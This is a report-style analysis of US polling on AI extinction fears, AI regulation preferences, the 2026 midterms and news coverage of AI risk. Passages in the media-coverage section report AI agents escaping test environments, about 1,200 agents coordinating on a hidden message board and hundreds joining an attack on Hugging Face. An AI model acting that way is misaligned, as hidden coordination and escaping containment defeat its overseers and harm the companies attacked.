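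In the spring 2026 survey, YouGov asked about extinction last, after questions about deepfakes, surveillance, harmful weapons and other possible results of AI. Concern about extinction was no higher than in 2023. Unless underlying concern had fallen since then, the earlier questions can't have raised it by much.

### AI alone and among other dangers

In YouGov's second poll in 2023, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction by the share of respondents concerned. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66%, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. AI came next at 46%, just ahead of an act of God, followed by an asteroid impact (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). The same share had been concerned about AI when YouGov asked about it alone, so listing other dangers made no visible difference.

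Far fewer Americans pick AI when a poll limits how many causes of extinction they can choose. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 16% put robots or AI among the three most likely causes, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic. Rethink Priorities allowed one choice, and 4% picked AI while 42% picked nuclear war. Concern about AI could still be widespread, because neither figure includes people who consider AI a grave danger but rank three others above it.

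Choice questions can also mislead about who is worried. In the August 2025 survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, which makes Republicans look more fearful of it. But 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. When *Politico* asked about AI by itself a year later, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Opinion may have changed over that year, as YouGov's figures for liberals suggest, but the change in format alone could have reversed which party looked more worried.

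Naming a particular danger seems to raise concern even when respondents have no choice to make. Before listing any causes, YouGov's second 2023 poll found that 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Nuclear weapons are only one way humanity could end, so consistent respondents should be at least as concerned about the general outcome. YouGov attributed the pattern to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific, easily pictured event more likely than the broader event that includes it. Concern about AI ending humanity was only three points higher than the general concern, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

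### Real beliefs or reflexive answers?

In all these polls, people may be agreeing with whatever the pollster puts in front of them. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction might still choose "somewhat concerned" because it seems a sensible answer to a question about the end of the world. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that its questions might elicit "pseudo-opinions". A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a comparison with climate change, where more than half of the young people in one survey had said humanity was doomed but support for European green parties hadn't surged.

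Yahoo's poll provides the best evidence for the objection. In it, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". If everyone rated both statements, at least 24% must have called both likely (63 plus 61, minus 100). The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because people can lose control of a system that is no smarter than they are. Some respondents may also use "somewhat likely" for anything with a fair chance of happening. But such broad agreement with statements that point in different directions suggests that many people said "likely" to most of what they read. Yahoo's figure of 53% for the destruction of humanity is therefore probably too high.

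General unease about technology may inflate the answers too. In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens the usual question about the end of the human race, but with "a technology" in place of AI (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026). According to YouGov's article on the survey, 41% were concerned, only four points fewer than were concerned about AI a few weeks later. Perhaps many people would give a similar answer whichever technology the pollster named. But the survey had already mentioned AI several times, so many respondents may have had it in mind.

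Respondents distinguished between dangers, which is evidence that they weren't simply agreeing with everything. They were less concerned about aliens than about nuclear weapons, and only 10% were concerned about all nine causes in YouGov's 2023 poll. Even if all of that 10% answered by reflex, another 36% of respondents were concerned about AI but not about everything else on the list. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' survey also clearly paid attention to the deadline. The results have been fairly stable too. YouGov's figure was the same with two different question orders and has stayed between 36% and 46% over three years, but this is weaker evidence because reflexive answers can also be stable.

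Differences between groups can also help to distinguish real concern from reflexive answers. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so AI users weren't simply more inclined to say they were concerned. The age gap is less convincing evidence. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI (60% and 30%), but the gap was about as wide for asteroids and alien invasion. Careless answers from young members of an opt-in panel could produce the same pattern.

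As another check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of the population considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. People who would be embarrassed to admit a belief, or to admit lacking one, may be more candid about what others think. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. If anything, this suggests that people were understating their own belief, but they may have misjudged everyone else.

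The objection therefore holds for some of the figures but not all. Many Americans do seem to have a loose view that AI might end humanity, and they repeat it when pollsters reword the question. But few seem to have a settled estimate of how likely it is or when it might happen, so small changes to a question's deadline or list of answers can change the result a lot.

### Which claims the polls support

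The polls support the claim that most Americans consider AI a possible threat to human survival. Quinnipiac and *Politico* both found majorities in September 2026, using different questions and kinds of sample. The polls don't show that most people thought so before the warnings of that summer and autumn, although the 2023 "could" question suggests they did.

The claim that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity has much weaker support. Among these polls, only Yahoo's found a majority who called that outcome likely, and its format seems to have encouraged agreement. The other questions about likelihood that set no deadline found 44% and 27%, so a fair estimate of the share who consider it likely would be between a quarter and a half.

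There is even less evidence that many people expect extinction soon. The 9% figure is more than three years old, and the share may have risen since. The figure may also have been too high to begin with, since online samples tend to exaggerate rare views, as Pew Research Center's benchmark study showed. However, Rethink Priorities excluded people who failed its attention checks.

The fear is also more than a fringe belief. In *Politico*'s poll, 17% chose "almost certain", the strongest answer available, and Landymore notes that Harris and Trump voters did so equally often. Even if half of that 17% answered carelessly, the rest would represent more than 20 million adults.

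## What do Americans want done about AI, and does it affect their votes?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and large majorities in both parties want the government to set rules for it. But few Americans ranked AI among the most important issues in 2026, and it probably decided few votes in that November's midterms, apart from local votes on data centers.

### How fast AI should develop

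In late September 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports these results from a poll of 2,140 people on a probability panel. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the poll.

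The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too fast hardly changed during the year, even after leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September. It was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 65% in a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a lower figure, half of voters, from another September poll.

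Even Pew's figure and AP-NORC's match less closely than they seem to. Pew Research Center let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" (63 divided by 84). Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, and 64% of them said "too fast". Either worry about the pace fell between February and September or, more plausibly, people who aren't sure tend to say "about right" when they have to choose.

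Polls also differ on how much the parties disagree. YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans answered "too quickly", while Labow reports 76% and 54%. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and he may have persuaded some Republicans between the two polls. But YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the difference between the polls could also come from who answered.

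### How the options shape the answer

People who think AI is moving too fast may still not want it stopped. In its September poll, Quinnipiac University asked which of four descriptions of what American AI companies should do came closest to people's own thinking. Forty-seven percent chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. A journalist could accurately report either that 77% want AI slowed or stopped, or that most people did not choose a stop. CBS News headlined its own September poll with the finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

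A pause gets much more support when pollsters ask about it separately. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares total far more than 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. In Quinnipiac's poll they would have had to pick one. If most of them preferred slowing down, both results can be right, because a pause could be the first choice of about three in ten Americans and acceptable to many more. YouGov's 2023 polls, which also asked about a pause by itself, found majorities for it too.

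Questions with only two options produce the largest majorities for caution. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither poll gave people the option of saying that the current pace was about right. If everyone who told AP-NORC "too fast" chose the slow option, about half of those who said "about right" would also have to choose it to reach 77%, even though they hadn't asked for any change. The wording also favors the slow option, since few people would choose an answer that sounds careless.

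Pollsters can test whether support for a policy depends on the alternative offered by changing that alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that compared mandatory safety and security standards with several other policies, one at a time. Voters chose the standards every time, and "no regulation" lost every time. This is stronger evidence than any single comparison, though the institute favours regulation and wrote all the options. The survey also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, an idea with no obvious downside for respondents.

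Quinnipiac University did mention a downside when it asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was 86%, with 9% opposed. But most Americans think AI is moving too fast, so many may have seen the slowdown as a benefit. A tougher question would mention something they dislike, such as higher prices or losing ground to China. Fox News did mention China in its question, and respondents still favored caution by a wide margin.

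### Rules, and who should make them

In a Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. Support for strict regulation was similar across parties in the Rutgers survey, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans, even though the two parties had switched places on which had more confidence in AI.

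Americans agree much less about who should write the rules. Gallup found that 54% favoured the government writing them and 53% favoured companies agreeing on a shared set, so some people must have chosen both. Only 16% would let each company make its own. More people, 72%, wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll on what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control, workers and innovation, but Republicans put more weight on economic growth and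 competition with China, and Democrats put more on the environment.

Many Americans want the government to act on AI, but most doubt that it can do so effectively. In February, 67% told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence. Most also distrust the leaders of AI companies, in whom 74% told Quinnipiac University they had little or no trust. Distrust of both government and companies may be why independent testing is so popular.

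Neither party has an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI and 21% trusted the Republican Party, while 39% said neither could be trusted. Only about half of each party's supporters chose their own party, and roughly three in ten said neither. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March, reported by The Washington Times (2026), also found that voters trusted neither party on AI.

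Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump on AI, but this had not given Democrats a lead. A science teacher in Utah told Ortutay and Sanders that his opposition to regulation frustrated her. She didn't expect Democrats to do better, because everyone in Washington was "just sitting there".

### Expecting extinction without ranking AI as a top issue

Many voters who think AI could end humanity don't rank it among their top issues. The clearest evidence comes from the magazine *The Argument*, which polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain, its director of political data, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

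About 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI (the 27% minus the 25%). So about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two issues (2 divided by 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 divided by 73). These figures are approximate because of rounding, but voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been only slightly more likely, if at all, to treat it as a top issue. Most of those who named AI didn't think extinction likely, so they presumably had other harms in mind, such as job loss.

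One explanation is that many of the 27% don't really believe extinction is likely. Saying so in a survey has no consequences for them, and other polls suggest that few Americans hold a settled view of how likely it is. People who firmly believed that everyone will die should rank AI higher among their priorities, but the 27% hardly did.

But people can also believe in a danger and still rank other issues above it. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares AI to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened.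 If he is right, AI could become a major issue very quickly, though Yank-Jacobs worries that this would take a crisis.

How soon people expect the danger may also matter. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years instead of the next ten, the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely more than doubled. Many of *The Argument*'s 27% may be thinking of something decades away. Voters choosing a representative for a two-year term have some reason to put nearer problems first.

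Others may feel that they can't do anything about AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, mentioned the film *The Terminator* to Ortutay and Sanders and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Low trust in government and both parties fits this explanation, but distrust doesn't usually keep an issue off people's lists of top problems, since the problem Americans name most often to Gallup is government and poor leadership. Helplessness about AI would have to come from something more specific, such as a belief that nobody can stop it. The Future of Life Institute did find that a majority expect superhuman AI to be developed.

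A comparison with climate change suggests that much of the gap has little to do with AI itself. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 34% put climate change among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, but only about 1% name the environment when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. Americans seem to rank distant dangers below current ones even when they take them seriously. That favours the explanations based on time and on more pressing problems, though it doesn't rule out disbelief, which could apply to climate change too. Jain's headline says these voters "don't care", which goes further than his data, since a voter limited to two issues can still care a great deal about a third.

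### Whether AI became more important in 2026

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In July 2026, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup (2026)). The share rounded to 1% in April and in the two surveys after July. This isn't evidence of a rise since July, because the share could have gone from 0.4% to 0.6%. In the latest of these surveys, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 10% immigration and 7% war in the Middle East.

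Gallup's categories probably understate AI's importance. Someone afraid of losing work to AI may answer "unemployment", and someone angry about a data center may answer "the cost of living". Still, few people named AI unprompted.

In NBC's election-day exit poll, a much larger share of voters, 56%, called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). This doesn't show that AI's importance soared during the autumn, because the question was so different. Voters didn't have to rank the subject against others, and the question combined AI with data centers, so the 56% could include both voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of extinction.

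### What AI did in the midterms

Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centers had become prominent in major races by October. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026) notes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches.

Analysts disagree about how much this affected the result. Hashim argued that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argued that AI was probably connected to issues that did influence votes, including the economy, corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. Trahan (2026),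 in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, claimed that voters had backed AI guardrails, but she is a Democratic member of Congress urging her party to act.

Hashim's view fits the evidence best. Six weeks before the election, almost equal shares of Americans trusted each party more on AI, and an issue is unlikely to make many voters switch parties if they see little difference between the parties on it. The results also depended more on candidates' party than on their AI policy. One campaign network that wants stricter AI rules backed candidates from both parties, and Gage reports that its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost.

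### Data centers and power bills

Local votes on data centers were far more decisive. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures in ten states, and the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are weak evidence about fear of AI. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a *Politico* poll in which 37% supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed one. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found only 21% in support at about the same time, so the initial level of support is uncertain, but the drop within *Politico*'s poll shows how much cost matters. More respondents also named higher electricity costs (29%) or blackouts (24%) as their biggest concern than job loss (21%).

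A vote against a data center can slow AI down whatever the voter's reason. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity.

The election may affect national AI policy in a similar way, even though few people based their vote on AI. Hashim says Democrats have repeatedly signalled that AI is a top priority. He expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would still have to sign it.

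## How have American news media covered AI risk?

Americans learn about the danger of an AI system escaping its developers' control largely from the news, since few people have seen it happen. Between 2022 and 2024, journalists wrote more about nearer harms, such as job losses and misuse. The risk of human extinction has been a leading story mainly in two periods, the spring of 2023 and September 2026, with more coverage in the second.

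### What the articles were about

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted the harms described in online news from the United States and five other countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, a database of online news worldwide, for 40 terms, most of them taken from *New York Times* articles about AI. The search returned 921,057 links, and 178,172 remained after they removed news aggregators and press-release sites. They were able to download 31,252 of those articles. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages, so the sample leans towards free news.

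GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, did most of the coding. It summarised each negative effect of AI that an article described, then assigned the effect to one of seven categories. It found 36,793 such effects in 12,385 articles. The researchers also coded 300 of the effects by hand, and against their labels the model had an F1 score of 0.90. (This score combines how many of the model's labels were right with how many of the true cases it found, and a perfect score is 1.)

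The table shows the share of US articles that mentioned each of four kinds of harm. One article could count towards several.

| Kind of harm | All US outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by malicious actors | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

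Another 20.0% of US articles mentioned failures or limits in the safety of AI systems. That category includes extinction and loss of control, but also chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so the share that mentioned extinction was presumably well below 20%.

Left- and right-leaning outlets often described different harms even when GPT-4o put them in the same category. Under misuse, right-leaning outlets reported that the government might "make AI woke", while left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right propaganda. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. On safety, left-leaning outlets tended to write about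 what AI couldn't do reliably, and right-leaning outlets about systems powerful enough to escape control or annihilate humanity. By September 2026, however, prominent Fox News hosts were playing down that danger.

These comparisons are less reliable than the overall figures. Only 5.8% of the 7,893 US articles, or about 460, came from right-leaning outlets, so a few prolific sites could have shaped the result. The differences in language come from examples the researchers picked out, not from a count.

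The harms that reporters covered least are among those the public fears most. In all six countries, over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency received the least coverage, and privacy received the second least. Yet privacy topped the Annenberg list of expected harms, and the erosion of human abilities and connections was the top risk named by concerned respondents in Pew's survey. The surveys are more recent than the articles, and coverage may have changed in between. But if people got their worries mainly from the news, the survey results should match the coverage more closely. Some of these fears probably come from using AI, or from watching children use it.

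Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, summarised research on reporters' sources in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024). He wrote that reporting on AI tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. Nielsen was discussing exaggerated claims about what the technology can do, but reporters who depend on company staff for those claims will probably depend on them for warnings too.

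Allaham and colleagues cite several studies that found a sharp increase in AI coverage in recent years. Their own results combine nearly three years of articles and so can't show when attention to extinction rose or fell.

### The peaks of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). *TIME* then ran an essay in which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that the debate had gone from a pause to bombing data centers in a few days, and that prestigious outlets were now scaremongering like tabloids.

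A second burst of coverage came in May. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Later that month, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *TIME*'s June cover read "The End of Humanity", with the letters "AI" highlighted, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

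Attention then moved elsewhere. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote in March 2026 that people had started using AI for work, school and children's parties and had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". This was an impression, not a count of articles. The underlying concern remained, with YouGov measuring about the same level in spring 2026 as in April 2023.

### September 2026, day by day

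On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic; only the last few months were at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting anything.

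PBS News Hour opened with the resignation on Wednesday. By then, current Anthropic employees had begun to back Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Fortune, 2026). His colleague Samuel Marks posted his own thread, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

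Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. *Wired*, *Time* and television anchor Anderson Cooper interviewed him too. Within about 48 hours of the post, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

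PBS News Hour reported that the post had more than 70 million views on Wednesday. Axios reported over 115 million the same day, and Forlini (2026), a reporter for *Fortune*, reported over 150 million by Thursday afternoon. These figures are worldwide, and X counts someone who sees a post twice as two views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, overstates how many people saw the post by treating 100 million views as 100 million accounts.

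Comparisons between posts are more reliable, because X counts views the same way for each. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. Coxon's post had roughly 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's.

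By Friday 11 September, Fox's media analyst Howard Kurtz had discussed the story on his podcast. The episode also covered Vice President Vance's appearance at a Republican convention and Trump's proposal to send adults $5,000 checks, according to *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026).

Coverage probably reached its largest television audiences the following Monday, 14 September, after leaders of three rival AI companies backed a slowdown. Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" and asked Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic* how worried viewers should be. "Extremely worried," he replied, and described how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Both quotations come from *BROADCAST BIAS* (Graham, 2026), a critical Fox News column reposted by the radio station WFMD.

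That afternoon, Trump dismissed the warnings in three posts on Truth Social. He declared himself the nation's "Hoax Buster" and called the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax, according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he also argued that the country couldn't afford to lose the AI race to China, said that the only guardrail it needed was a smart president, and attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

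A few hours later, ABC and NBC both led their evening news with AI. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, an article for the conservative watchdog NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) argued that CBS was more measured and let viewers decide for themselves. On ABC, David Muir began with "President Trump rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI". (Graham dates Muir's words to the 15th, but Bonilla had posted a clip of his introduction by 1:11 that morning.) Trump's denial helped the story get coverage because it turned a six-day-old warning into a new conflict between the president and the heads of the industry, which is the kind of story political reporters know how to cover.

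### Fox News and the following weeks

Several of Fox's best-known hosts sided with the president. Decoding Fox News, a newsletter hostile to the network, summarised 20 hours of Fox programmes from the week ending 20 September (*Fox News*, 2026). Greg Gutfeld compared AI to a kitchen blender. Jesse Watters said AI had put the world "on the precipice of something beautiful" and might need a little regulation in ten or 20 years. He added that if he was wrong, nobody would know, "because we'll all be dead". He also called Coxon a "suspicious whistleblower", noted that the warning came just before a huge share offering, and said that AI companies were aligning themselves with Democrats.

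The newsletter's examples don't represent everything Fox broadcast, because they are the remarks its author found most damning from a few opinion shows. Fox also interviewed Coxon. Bode (2026) reports in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that Coxon used the appearance to suggest that Trump could strike a good deal with China, and agreed with Trump that climate doomsday scenarios were "overplayed". Fox's scepticism began before Trump's posts. One host, Dana Perino, said she had been very sceptical the week before.

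There doesn't seem to be a published count of television mentions, articles or online searches for these weeks, so the amount of coverage and how fast it declined aren't known precisely. The coverage lasted at least three weeks. On 19 September, the public radio programme *On the Media* devoted an episode to the subject, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. On 30 September, 22 days after Coxon's post, ABC and CBS were still covering the dangers of AI because a White House summit had ended without new regulations. Houck (2026), in *We Are DOOMED*, accused both networks of a meltdown, so CBS had lost the approval NewsBusters gave it two weeks before.

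### Why this warning spread

More senior people had made Coxon's argument before him. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, but the letter drew much less attention.

Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centers had prepared the audience. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) made a similar connection and called AI a central issue in the midterms, though very few voters ranked it among their top concerns. But the backlash can't be the whole explanation. Lichtenberg dates the turn in opinion on data centers to February and March 2026, so the audience for the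 July letter should have been just as ready.

He also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so that others hear it more often. Something as trivial as which accounts happened to share a post early can set one off. That would explain why one of several near-identical warnings spread so much further than the rest. But this explanation is very hard to test afterwards, because it fits almost any sudden success. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right.

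Coxon told *Wired* it was mostly timing, because several AI systems had recently escaped from their test environments. Some of those escapes happened before the July letter, but investigators published more details in late August and early September. Public support from Hubinger and Marks probably mattered too. Coxon's post alone gave reporters a story about one unhappy employee, but by the next day senior people still working at Anthropic had agreed with him.

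### Did reporters test the claims?

Many critics thought reporters had simply passed the warnings on. Bode, a technology writer, objected that Coxon and others had offered "zero evidence" and that the press had treated Coxon's resignation as heroic whistleblowing. His earlier post, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argued that the focus on doomsday hid the deadlier problem that the country's regulators no longer function. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the British writer Jones (2026) complained that journalists repeated round numbers such as 10% or 20% and seldom asked where they came from. Ball (2026), also British, argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators, because most of the industry's predictions have been wrong.

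Conservative critics also found the coverage sensational. Graham accused the networks of offering "forecasts, not facts". His column and the two NewsBusters articles count as one source, since he works for the Media Research Center, which runs NewsBusters. Bonilla and Bode both suspected that the alarm would lead to laws protecting the big AI companies from competition, a version of the charge that such warnings are marketing.

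Bode's criticism goes too far in places. He says the press told the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone. Coxon feared that people would lose control of AI, which doesn't require it to be conscious. Bode's phrase "zero evidence" is also inaccurate. The summer's incidents are evidence that AI agents sometimes act against their developers' intentions and that containment can fail. They are much weaker evidence for extinction, which would require systems far more capable than today's and a long series of failures to stop them.

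Reporters also had good grounds to cover Coxon's main factual claim, that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names, and the belief is news whether or not it is true. But the critics are right that reporters could then easily slide from "they believe this" to "this is so", especially with a number attached. Muir told ABC's viewers that a former AI researcher had warned of a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in a decade. The figure appears to come from Hubinger, who was a current employee and gave it as his personal view. The broadcast therefore seems to have misdescribed its source and left out that the number was a judgement rather than a measurement.

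flyingpenguin's blog post *LA Times Reports AI as Today's Satanic Panic* checked a *Los Angeles Times* column line by line and found more serious mistakes. The columnist cited the AI employees' letter in support of a pause, but the employees explicitly stated that they were not asking for a pause or slowdown now, only for the tools to coordinate one later. The column also merged two separate events, which would have given readers the impression of one larger and stranger conspiracy. In the first, which the research groups METR and Redwood described on 26 August, roughly 1,200 AI agents exchanged 70,000 messages on a hidden board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the second, reported on 4 September, AI agents made 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki. The post adds that the investigators of the attack used $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's own models, which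 reporters could have mentioned when they presented the findings as independent.

One bad column and one imprecise introduction are too few to show how often reporters made errors. Measuring that would require checking a random sample of the September coverage against the original documents.

Even journalists who took the warning seriously found the coverage lacking in substance. Forlini wrote that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do. In Dublin, Linehan wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

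### The case that the coverage was overdue

Some journalists had long thought that their profession was too sceptical of AI. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein reported that person after person in AI companies and government was telling him AI would soon match people at any cognitive task. His colleague Kevin Roose then warned that journalists, like nearly everyone else, were underestimating what was coming. The technology reporter Casey Newton had argued that sceptics played down AI's abilities. If they were right, sceptical reporting left audiences unprepared.

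Coxon defended himself by saying he had revealed nothing secret. He told *Time* it was "kind of insane" to call him a doomer when the heads of AI companies had said similar things in public. That supports the coverage, since the evening news had been slow to lead with a danger that the industry's leaders acknowledged. It also supports some of the criticism, because if the statements had been public for years, reporters had had years to ask how anyone arrived at the percentages.

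The case for earlier coverage is strongest for the incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face had a real company as its victim and left records that outsiders could examine. A newsroom could have led with it that month, or with METR and Redwood's report in August, without deciding whether AI will end humanity. The networks instead used the attack in September as a supporting detail in a story about whether AI would kill everyone.

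## How do podcasts and online videos reach people, and how is their reach measured?

In late August 2026, 59% of American adults often got news on a digital device, such as a phone or computer, while 31% often got it from television, according to *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026). Podcasts and online videos have large audiences, and a host can spend two hours on AI, which might get two minutes on the evening news. But the audience figures that hosts and platforms publish rarely show how many Americans heard about AI, or for how long.

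### Who listens and watches

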